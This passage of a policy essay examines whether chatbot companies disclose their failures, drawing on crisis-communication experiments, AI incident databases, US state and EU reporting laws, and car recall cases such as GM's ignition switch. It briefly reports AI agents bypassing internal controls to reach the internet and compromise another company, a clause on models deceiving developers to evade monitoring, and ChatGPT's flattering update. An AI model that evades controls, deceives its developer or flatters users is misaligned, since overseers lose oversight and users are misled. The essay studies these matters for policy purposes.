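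The second experiment used a real paint and chemicals manufacturer and a story about chemical waste spilled into the Rhine. The 71 students gave the company an average trust score of 2.81 out of 5 when it had announced the spill, and 2.54 when an environmental group had. But who announced it made a significant difference only when the students had also read about the company's past troubles, such as shareholder protests and falling profits. It made little difference when they had read about the company's successes. Fennis and Stroebe found the same pattern in a third experiment, in which 74 students read about an insurer that had wrongly rejected customers' claims. Admitting the failure first helped the insurer when it had a bad reputation, but not enough to match the same insurer with a good reputation.

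Fennis and Stroebe attribute this to surprise. People expect a disreputable company to hide things, so they give it credit when it doesn't. If someone else reveals the problem, people may also infer that the company was hiding it and that it must be serious. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the chatbot makers people trust most have the least to gain from admitting a failure first, which is a problem for anyone relying on reputation to produce disclosure.

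The kind of failure may also matter. Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink (2018), at the University of Twente, tested 180 Dutch participants in *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type*. Overall, self-disclosure improved participants' trust, attitude to the brand and willingness to buy. The benefit appeared when the company had done something immoral, but not when the crisis was a harmful product. This is hard to reconcile with the result for the cholesterol pill, which was a harmful product and produced the largest effect of all. The two studies measured different things, and neither is large enough to settle the question.

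A chatbot that gives the wrong drug dose resembles a harmful product, whereas knowingly training a chatbot to keep distressed users talking is a moral failure by the company. If Hegner and colleagues are right, a company gains no reputational benefit from admitting that its chatbot gave a wrong dose.

Admitting a failure first also works less well on suspicious readers. *Weathering the crisis* (Lee, 2016) found that the benefit disappeared when participants were explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (Kim and Lee, 2021) collected written opinions from 286 people in South Korea, some of whom saw such admissions as selfish and irresponsible. In its experiment with another 426 Koreans, admitting the failure first still led people to judge the company's ethics more favourably, but it improved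 the company's credibility only when good action followed. Many people hear about AI companies' announcements from journalists and critics who discuss the company's motives, so the benefit is probably smaller outside the laboratory.

A company might reduce that suspicion by saying why it is confessing. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, tested this in six experiments with 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. The wrongdoer was a man called Brian, either a politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation or a doctor whose patient had suffered complications. In the main experiment, which had 201 participants, Brian the politician scored as follows for trustworthiness on a nine-point scale:

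| What the students read | Average trust |
|---|---|
| An oversight committee revealed the donation | 3.76 |
| Brian revealed it | 4.75 |
| Brian revealed it and explained why he was confessing | 5.63 |
| Brian revealed it and explained how he had found the problem | 5.73 |

Across all six experiments, the effects were smaller. Confessing increased trust slightly, with an effect size of 0.13 on the same scale as a correlation. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues give the same figure for the further gain from explaining, but their test statistics (6.97 for confessing, about 3.6 for each explanation) suggest that this gain was only about half as large. Giving both explanations worked slightly less well than giving one. Whether Brian had also put things right made no difference, which conflicts with the Korean result, perhaps because people are more cynical about companies than about individuals.

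Brian gave flattering reasons for confessing. He said he didn't want to break the public's trust, and that his team had found the donation through an extensive investigation. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues accept that the true reasons can count against the person confessing, for example if an employee had threatened to go public. A company that discloses a failure because a reporter has asked for comment is in a similar position.

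In the largest single experiment, Alriyami showed 940 American Twitter users tweets about hypothetical crises at Dow, Cadillac, Nestlé and Southwest Airlines. People found the company more credible, and were more willing to buy from it, when the news came from its own account than when it came from The New York Times. There is much less evidence from real crises. Zhou and Shin's *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* compared six pairs of real crises. In each pair, one organisation had broken its own news and the other had not. They concluded that self-disclosure may not work the same way, or as strongly, in every culture.

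### Experiments on AI failures

Few researchers have run such experiments on AI, and the two below tested what a company says after its failure is exposed, rather than whether it discloses the failure first. PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis* describes a study by Sera Choi, a doctoral student at Colorado State University. Participants read about an invented company whose AI recruiting tool favoured men. The company either apologised and promised changes, said that the tool's bias did not reflect its own views, or denied the problem. Denial worked worst, and the other two responses did about equally well. Choi concluded that acknowledging the problem is what counts. PR Daily gives no sample size or scores, so it isn't clear how much worse denial was.

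In the main experiment by Jimenez Barreto and colleagues, 586 Americans read a news story about an invented airline whose chatbot had failed. The story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. The airline then denied responsibility and blamed customers for misusing the chatbot, with or without expressing sympathy for them.

The sympathetic version earned the airline a reputation score of about 4.3 out of 7, whoever the news story had blamed. Without sympathy, the score was 3.96 if the story had also blamed customers and 3.46 if it had blamed anyone else. So a company can limit the damage by blaming its users, as X did over Grok's sexualised images, provided that it also expresses sympathy.

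This doesn't contradict Choi's finding, because Choi's company denied that there was a problem, while the airline denied only that the problem was its fault. Jimenez Barreto and colleagues also had no group that read an apology, so they can't say whether sympathetic blame works better than an honest admission. Their result is still a reason not to rely on reputation in place of a disclosure rule. The airline's reputation improved with the tone of its statement, and whether the statement was true played no part in the experiment.

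### What the experiments leave out

Most participants in these studies read one short story, usually invented, and filled in a questionnaire soon afterwards. Many were students. They had not been hurt by the product and weren't going to sue. The studies therefore provide little evidence of how courts, regulators, investors or injured users would react, and these groups may account for most of what a serious failure costs a company. None of the studies measured whether disclosure made a product safer.

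The company experiments also compare only two ways for the public to learn of a failure, from the company or from somebody else. A company can also say nothing and hope the failure stays secret. Fennis and Stroebe suggest that the choice probably depends most on how confident the company is that it can keep the secret. They also describe an experiment on a politician's scandal that, unlike the company experiments, included people who never heard about it. Confession raised people's willingness to vote for him almost to the level of that group, so he would still have done slightly better if the scandal had stayed secret.

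### How often companies respond in practice

Outside the laboratory, few companies volunteer an account of an incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The database's editors began marking official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and since then only 5.8% of new incidents have had one.

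Even that figure is too high. Richards and colleagues read the marked reports and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition of a response, which requires a direct public acknowledgement from the company responsible. Some described the reactions of victims or lawmakers. Others quoted a company answering a reporter's question, often by blaming someone else. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a 2016 chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch. Richards and colleagues found no responses in cases where a business had deployed another company's language model.

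*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure from a different collection, the AIAAIC repository of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 1,060 cases, 541 (51%) included a public statement by the party responsible for the harm. Only 15% included any remedy, a category that covers fines and dismissals as well as payments to victims. Just 6% mentioned compensation.

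The gap between 5.8% and 51% comes largely from what the researchers counted. Xiao and colleagues included denials, justifications and replies to critics, such as Tesla's release of vehicle logs to suggest that a driver had caused a crash. They also counted statements by individual users who had caused harm with AI. Such users appear in 76 of the 541 cases. The methods also differed. Volunteer editors marked responses in the AI Incident Database as reports came in, while Xiao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to search the text of every case. In a sample that people also checked, the model identified actions correctly 87% of the time.

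A third count shows how much the result depends on the definition of a response. Popchanovska and colleagues looked for any reported action by anyone, including police, courts and regulators, and found at least one in 1,136 of 1,200 entries (95%) from the AI Incident Database. Richards and colleagues found 5.8% in the same database. Anyone who quotes a response rate for AI incidents should therefore say whose responses it covers and whether a denial counts.

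Popchanovska and colleagues also looked for denial and avoidance in three collections, and found them in only 3.3% to 4.4% of the records they classified. They think these figures are probably too low, because a company that says nothing rarely gives journalists anything to report.

None of these figures measures the share of AI failures that companies admit. The collections draw mainly on the news, which favours surprising and controversial cases, and the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on reports in English. More importantly, the collections omit any failure that a company has kept quiet. They can show how companies behave once a failure is public, but not how many failures never become public, which is what a company would most like to know before deciding whether to admit one.

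### When silence is cheaper

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose a company finds a failure that nobody outside knows about. Let p be the probability that someone else will reveal it, Lₜ the company's loss if they do, and Lₛ its loss if it makes the announcement itself. Silence costs p × Lₜ on average, while announcing costs Lₛ for certain. A company that considers only its own average losses will therefore announce the failure when

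p > Lₛ / Lₜ

If exposure by others would cost the company $10 million and its own announcement would cost $6 million, the threshold is 6/10 = 0.6. This assumes that speaking first cuts the loss by 40%, which is generous given the experiments. The company still does better by keeping quiet unless it thinks exposure is more than 60% likely. This calculation leaves out harm to users who keep receiving dangerous answers in the meantime, unless their injuries eventually cost the company money.

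The experiments suggest that the threshold is often higher. Fennis and Stroebe found no significant advantage in admitting a failure first for a company with a good reputation, and Hegner and colleagues found none for harmful products. If Lₛ equals Lₜ, the threshold is 1 and the company never gains by admitting the failure first.

Admitting a failure first could also raise a company's legal costs, because the announcement may give victims evidence that they would otherwise have had to find themselves. *How to tell the crisis*, a study of companies that report their own violations, describes a long-standing tension between lawyers and crisis teams, in which crisis teams favour quick, full disclosure and companies often hesitate for fear of the legal consequences.

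Some chatbot failures are much more likely to be exposed than others. Grok posted its praise of Hitler in public, so xAI could not have hidden it. A wrong drug dose given to a few hundred people in private conversations may never come out, particularly since the company can correct the chatbot overnight without telling anyone. A carmaker, by contrast, has to contact owners to get their cars repaired. The low chance of exposure may explain why companies rarely disclose failures that the public hasn't noticed, although the companies may not have found those failures themselves.

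However, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that people find a confession more credible when the wrongdoing was unlikely to come out otherwise. That would make Lₛ slightly smaller for well-hidden failures, but it would have to be much smaller for announcing to be the better choice. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the company loses an average of 1 by staying silent, so the loss from announcing would have to fall from 6 to below 1.

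A legal penalty for concealment changes the calculation much more. Suppose a company must pay 20 if it hid a failure that others later expose. Exposure now costs it 10 + 20 = 30, and the threshold falls from 0.6 to 6/30 = 0.2. The company now has a reason to announce many failures that it would otherwise have kept quiet, but it will still hide those with less than a 20% chance of coming out. To reach those as well, the penalty has to be larger than Lₛ/p − Lₜ, which rises steeply as exposure becomes less likely:

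| Chance of exposure | Penalty above which announcing is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 2% | 290 |

At a 2% chance of exposure, the penalty has to be 29 times what exposure alone would have cost the company. Few legislatures would approve that for a fault that might be minor, and few courts would want to impose it. It would usually be more practical to make exposure more likely, for example through audits of the logs or protection for whistleblowers, or to make announcing cheaper. If leniency from regulators toward companies that came forward reduced the cost of announcing from 6 to 3, the penalty of 20 would be enough at a 10% chance of exposure instead of 20%.

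All of this assumes the company knows about the failure. A concealment penalty only works if someone can prove the company knew, which is a good reason to require companies to record when they first learned of a problem. On its own, the penalty also gives a company a reason not to search its logs, because nobody can punish it for hiding a failure it never found.

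## What AI laws already require companies to report

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all passed laws that require AI companies to report certain failures to a government office, with fines for companies that don't. These laws cover few of the failures a chatbot is likely to have. The state laws are mostly about disasters, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. California also has two laws on companion chatbots, but neither requires companies to report individual incidents to the state.

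### State laws on frontier models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have started to. They must report every "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gets at, changes or steals the model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
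- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

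A developer would probably have nothing to report under SB 53 if its chatbot gave thousands of people the same wrong dose of a heart drug and 60 of them died. The death toll would meet the law's threshold, but the law doesn't include giving a wrong dose in its list of covered conduct, and it would be hard to call 60 separate conversations a single incident.

Deceiving the developer is the only reportable incident under SB 53 that requires no harm, so it is the only one that covers near misses. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes an event that might qualify. In July 2026 OpenAI said that some of its AI agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The deception clause would require OpenAI to report this only if the agents deceived the company rather than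 simply getting past its controls, and SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques".

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one that closely follows SB 53. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Both states use California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, but they give developers much less time:

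| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
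| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The start date and fines for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* come from Carahsoft's summary of the signed Act. Carahsoft sells technology to governments. The wording on reasonable belief comes from the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Act.

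When the reporting period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. In New York, a developer with good evidence of an incident has 72 hours to report it, even if its engineers are still investigating. In California, the same developer could argue that the period doesn't start until the investigation is over, because it hasn't discovered an incident before then.

All three states also let members of the public file reports, but the agencies only have to review those from developers. These reports are very short. A developer gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' forms also include a question about whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. A developer does not have to say how many people were affected or when it first knew, the facts companies most often left out of their own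 accounts. It may send a correction or update but doesn't have to. New York's office could fix some of this without new legislation because it can require more information, including about what happens after an incident.

The fines are also small. California and New York can fine a developer for failing to report only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the $1 million maximum for a first violation is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company that could be fined. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but can't be fined for failing to do so.

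Illinois will also require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. In the engrossed bill, the audit covers the section on safety frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. So the auditors would check that a developer has a written process for identifying incidents, but not necessarily that it reported the ones it found.

### The EU's two reporting duties

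The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems (Article 73) and the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55). Both articles use the term "serious incident", which is much broader than California's "critical safety incident". As Digital Policy Alert summarises it, the term covers events that directly or indirectly kill even one person or seriously damage people's health, property or the environment. It also covers violations of fundamental rights and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

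The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer (the business using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer must tell the provider "immediately", which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

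Few chatbots are high-risk in this sense. The category covers AI used for listed purposes, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A chatbot that ranks job candidates would normally qualify, but one offered to the public for general conversation normally would not.

The EU's requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the EU postponed the requirements in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Many summaries still give the original start date of 2 August 2026.

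The effect on Article 73 is less clear. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. The law firm Steptoe notes that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates, so Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the rules for determining which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections. The most natural reading is that providers will have nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027. Even then, a system already on the market will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly, so companies that update their chatbots every few weeks will have to decide which update counts as a significant change.

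The European Commission also does not seem to have published final guidance on Article 73, so the 24-hour limit for deployers is still only a proposal. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation that ran until 7 November 2025, and Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected a final version to apply from August 2026.

Article 55 is more important for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this status for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" any serious incidents (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.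 This duty began on 2 August 2025, and fines for breaching it became available a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

"Without undue delay" is vague, and the draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't help, because the European Commission (2025) excluded Article 55 from it. The deadlines are instead in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can sign and then use to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send a first report within a set time of learning that their model was involved:

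- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment

The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. Its reports should describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the root cause. These reports are much closer to an engineering postmortem than anything the American states ask for.

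The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert (2025). Act legal says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies' lawyers slightly less reluctant to file.

### California's laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service are exempt. According to a California State Assembly analysis, operators must have a protocol to stop their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

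From 1 July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals their chatbots made in the previous calendar year. The office publishes the data.

The number of referrals shows how often the safeguard worked but not how often it failed. If ChatGPT referred a user to a crisis line and gave an unsafe answer many messages later, as OpenAI has admitted can happen, the conversation would add one referral to the annual total. If the chatbot missed the danger, the conversation would add nothing. A fall in referrals could therefore mean either that fewer users were in distress or that the safeguard had got worse.

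SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, goes further for users under 18. State officials filed it as law on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. An earlier version, described in a California Legislature committee analysis, would have given researchers access to anonymised audit data and required the attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits. The final text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), includes neither provision.

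Under the final text, an operator that allows children to use its companion chatbot must set up a channel for anyone to report a child safety incident to the company. The law doesn't require the operator to pass on anything it receives. Separately, the attorney general must open a channel for consumer complaints by January 2028. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the bill's sponsors, describes an incident reporting mechanism "overseen by the Attorney General", which could give the impression that the reports companies receive go to the state.

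If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. If it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent as soon as practicable, if it hasn't already. It must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years once it knows of such harm or has notified a parent of an imminent threat.

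This duty to keep the conversations could help families a great deal, since at least one lawsuit has involved a dispute over missing chat logs. But if the operator never notified a parent of a threat, the duty applies only once it knows about both the harm and its link to the chatbot. An operator that sent no notice and never heard of the child's death has no duty to keep anything, and the law gives it little reason to find out. Public prosecutors can sue under this law over a failure to notify the family after a death or to keep the records, but families can't.

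The penalties are better designed than those in SB 53 because they grow with the number of children affected. A court can impose up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so an intentional violation affecting 1,000 children could cost $15 million.

Operators must also commission an independent child safety audit by January 2029 and another every two years. After each audit, they must send a summary to the attorney general and publish a shorter one. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. An audit might reveal that a company handles incidents badly, but the results could arrive years after an incident.

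### General laws and federal guidance

The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, as Merken and Scarcella explain. The three state laws allow developers to follow an equivalent federal rule instead if one is adopted. Several older laws already cover some chatbot failures.

All 50 US states require companies to tell people when a data breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, though the kinds differ by state. Some states also require notice to a regulator. If a chatbot shows a man's conversation about his drinking to a stranger, he might have a right to be told in one state but not in another. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers all personal data. A company must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.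 It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The rule would cover a serious theft of chat logs but not a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, which isn't a cybersecurity incident even if it lowers the share price.

Federal law also requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it. This can include realistic AI-generated images of real children. However, a company can report these images without explaining why its system produced them.

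The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Merken and Scarcella note that these could include hiding known dangers or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. The FTC's power therefore discourages false statements more than silence, because a company that has never made claims about its chatbot's medical advice faces less risk of FTC action than one that has advertised it as safe.

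In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added a set of voluntary practices, which don't require any company to report an incident.

### Binding duties in other countries

Sources disagree about how many other countries have binding duties, and the answer depends on what counts as reporting an incident. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, is the closest to the EU's approach because it requires developers and providers to notify the authorities of serious incidents. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers, including chatbot companies, to report illegal content to the authorities when they find it, but this duty does not cover legal answers that harm someone.

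South Korea's AI Basic Act is a borderline case. It requires developers of the largest models to monitor and respond to safety incidents and to show the government how they do so, but not to report each incident. If reports of illegal content count, at least two countries, Vietnam and China, seem to require companies to report incidents. Otherwise, at least one does.

### Four past cases under these laws

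The table applies these laws to four of the cases described earlier. "Hypothetical" means the law was not yet in force at the time. The table omits Article 73 because none of the chatbots was a high-risk system. The section numbers for the state frontier laws are California's, and the New York and Illinois definitions would give the same results.

| Case | State frontier laws | California's chatbot laws | EU AI Act, Article 55 | Other laws |
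|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's leak of conversation titles and payment details, March 2023 | Not reportable (hypothetical): no injury, § 22757.11(d) | Not reportable (hypothetical): no duty to report single incidents | Unclear (hypothetical): may infringe fundamental rights, Article 3(49)(c) | Reportable: GDPR, Article 33 |
| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | Not reportable (hypothetical): no known injury or deception of the developer, § 22757.11(d) | Not reportable (hypothetical): § 21812(d)(5) restricts flattery of children but requires no report | Unclear (hypothetical): depends on serious harm to health, Article 3(49)(a) | Not reportable: no data breach |
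| ChatGPT and Adam Raine, April 2025 | Not reportable (hypothetical): one death, without loss of control, § 22757.11(d)(2) and (3) | Not reportable to the state (hypothetical): parents notified and records kept, § 21812.5 | Unclear (hypothetical): a death counts, but cause is disputed, Article 3(49)(a) | Not reportable: no data breach |
| Grok's sexualised images, from December 2025 | Not reportable: not among the acts in § 22757.11(c) | Not reportable (hypothetical): no duty to report single incidents | Unclear: rights infringed, Article 3(49)(c), but the model may not qualify, Article 51 | Reportable in part: known images of children, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A |

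The only two clearly reportable cases fall under laws that are not specific to AI. The 2023 leak was an ordinary data breach, so it didn't matter that the product was a chatbot.

Adam Raine's death is the hardest case. Under the state frontier laws, a single death counts only if it followed theft of the model's weights, tampering with them, or a "loss of control", a phrase that none of the three laws defines. The phrase usually refers to a model that its developer can't stop, and OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off at any time. Someone could still argue that OpenAI loses control of ChatGPT when its safety training weakens in a long conversation.

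The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a death that a chatbot indirectly led to, and a company that signed the Code of Practice would have ten days to report it. The company could still argue that its chatbot wasn't a cause, and Article 55 does not make clear whether a death in California counts. OpenAI would also have had until August 2027 to comply for GPT-4o, because the model was on the market before August 2025.

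Grok continued to produce sexualised images in January 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, but the law's list of acts does not include making sexual images of people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that are designed to generate such images, or that foreseeably generate them and lack reasonable safeguards from the provider. The ban does not itself require providers to report violations.

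None of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to report the flattering update, even though it could have affected anyone using ChatGPT at the time. Under the EU's definition, someone would have to show that the flattery seriously harmed a person's health. OpenAI was best placed to look for such harm in its logs, but it would have had to report the update only if it found some.

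## How carmakers report defects and recalls

Most of the AI laws above require a report only after serious harm. American car law also requires carmakers to report a dangerous defect when they find one, even if it hasn't hurt anyone. Manufacturers can now change the software in many cars overnight, so recent recalls give some idea of how such a rule might work for chatbots.

### The steps of a recall

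A recall is the correction or removal of a product already sold. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates car safety, oversees car recalls under a law from 1966. The procedure has four steps:

1. The manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety-related defect, meaning one that creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash.
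2. It sends NHTSA a defect report within five working days.
3. It notifies the owners within 60 days of filing that report.
4. It fixes the fault free of charge.

Manufacturers can meet the five-day deadline because the first report may be incomplete. Under NHTSA's *49 C.F.R. Part 573*, it has to identify the manufacturer, the vehicles and the defect, but manufacturers can send the rest later. The truck maker International Harvester asked for 15 days instead (Carter, 1971, *FMVSR Interpretation*), but the limit is still five.

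The report is public. NHTSA requires it to describe the defect, the vehicles involved, the main events that led to the decision, the remedy and the schedule for the recall.

The manufacturer doesn't need a remedy before it files a defect report. If it has none after 60 days, it sends owners an interim notice, then a second notice when the repair is ready. According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), 79% of vehicle recalls between 2021 and 2025 had a final remedy within about two months, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles.

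Manufacturers start most recalls themselves. NHTSA says it influenced only 123 of the 997 recalls in 2025, but those covered 15.8 million vehicles and other products, slightly more than the other 874 combined. Companies may be slower to report defects that are expensive to fix, though NHTSA may also focus on larger problems. The agency can order a recall if a manufacturer refuses, but it almost never does. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* describes a case involving air bag inflators that were probably imported illegally.

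### When a manufacturer has "decided"

Carmakers have five days to report a safety-related defect. Under the U.S. Code, that time runs from when the manufacturer "first decides" that the defect exists, so a company could delay its report by delaying its decision.

NHTSA tries to prevent this by counting the reporting deadline from when the company knew, or should have known, about the defect. *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, by the law firm Honigman, explains that a manufacturer can't refuse to decide whether a defect exists once the available information suggests one. But no set number of incidents makes a fault a defect. A severe fault needs fewer incidents than a mild one, and companies can disagree with NHTSA about how severe a fault is and how many incidents are enough.

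Metal debris left in some Hyundai engines could make them stall while the car was moving. When NHTSA raised the problem in June 2015, Hyundai replied that it wasn't a safety matter, because drivers heard loud noises or saw a warning light first and were taking their cars in. A Hyundai committee decided on a recall on 2 September, and the company filed its report on 10 September, the fifth working day after the decision, allowing for a public holiday. Hyundai recalled more models in 2017 and again filed on the fifth working day.

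Both reports were on time by Hyundai's dates, but NHTSA asserted that both recalls were late and that some of Hyundai's reports were inaccurate. Hyundai disagreed but accepted a $140 million penalty in a settlement, NHTSA's *Consent Order*. Of this, Hyundai had to pay $54 million and spend $40 million on a test laboratory and better analysis of safety data. NHTSA deferred the rest.

### Early-warning data

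Congress took another approach to the problem after the Firestone tyre failures. In August 2000 Firestone recalled millions of tyres, many of them fitted to Ford Explorers, because the tread could peel off at speed. Firestone had been receiving injury and damage claims for years, and Ford had already replaced tyres in several other countries. NHTSA had seen little of this information because the companies did not have to send it until they decided there was a defect.

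Later that year Congress passed the TREAD Act, and NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) put its early-warning provisions into effect. Larger manufacturers now send NHTSA quarterly data on claims involving deaths and injuries, along with counts of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports. Submitting this data isn't an admission of a defect. NHTSA looks for unusual patterns and scores possible defects by how often they occur, how severe they are and how easily a driver would notice them.

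Under NHTSA's *49 CFR Part 579*, companies only have to search the records and systems where they normally keep such information.

Regulators still have to act on the data. In 2007, NHTSA staff used complaints and early-warning data to propose investigating airbags that failed to open in the Chevrolet Cobalt and a similar car, both made by General Motors (GM), but the agency decided not to open an investigation.

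### General Motors' ignition switch

The cause was an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags.

GM knew before it sold the first cars that the switch didn't meet its own specification. Tests in 2001 and 2002 had shown this, but the engineer in charge, who wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell", approved the switch. In 2005 GM told the public that the stalling was not a safety problem, and rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. GM admitted these facts, which come from the statement attached to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

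By spring 2012, some GM staff knew the ignition switch could stop airbags from inflating in fatal crashes. GM's procedure required several groups to review a suspected defect before three vice presidents voted on a recall. Staff kept the problem "offline", outside this procedure, because they wanted answers to every question that NHTSA, journalists and customers might ask before they told anyone. GM reported the defect on 7 February 2014, about 20 months late.

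GM's first report on its ignition switch defect covered 619,122 vehicles, and two more reports in the next seven weeks raised the total to 2,190,934. By September 2015 GM had acknowledged 15 deaths. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports that GM's compensation fund had accepted 124 death claims.

In May 2014 GM agreed to pay $35 million for reporting its faulty ignition switches late. The law allowed fines of up to $7,000 per vehicle, or more than $15 billion in this case, but capped the total for related violations at $35 million, about $16 per car. A fine that small adds little to what a company would lose if it hid a defect and was found out. Officials wanted Congress to raise the cap to $300 million, according to CBS News' *GM Gets Record Fine For Reacting Too Slowly To Faulty Ignition Switches*.

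GM's larger penalty came in September 2015, when it forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor in return for deferred prosecution. Prosecutors had charged it with concealing facts from NHTSA and with wire fraud, because late reporting is not itself a crime.

Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM may also no longer delay a meeting about a recall on the grounds that it hasn't yet found the exact cause of a defect or a way to fix it. AI developers need a similar rule, because they may stop a harmful behaviour long before they can explain it.

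### Crashes involving automated driving

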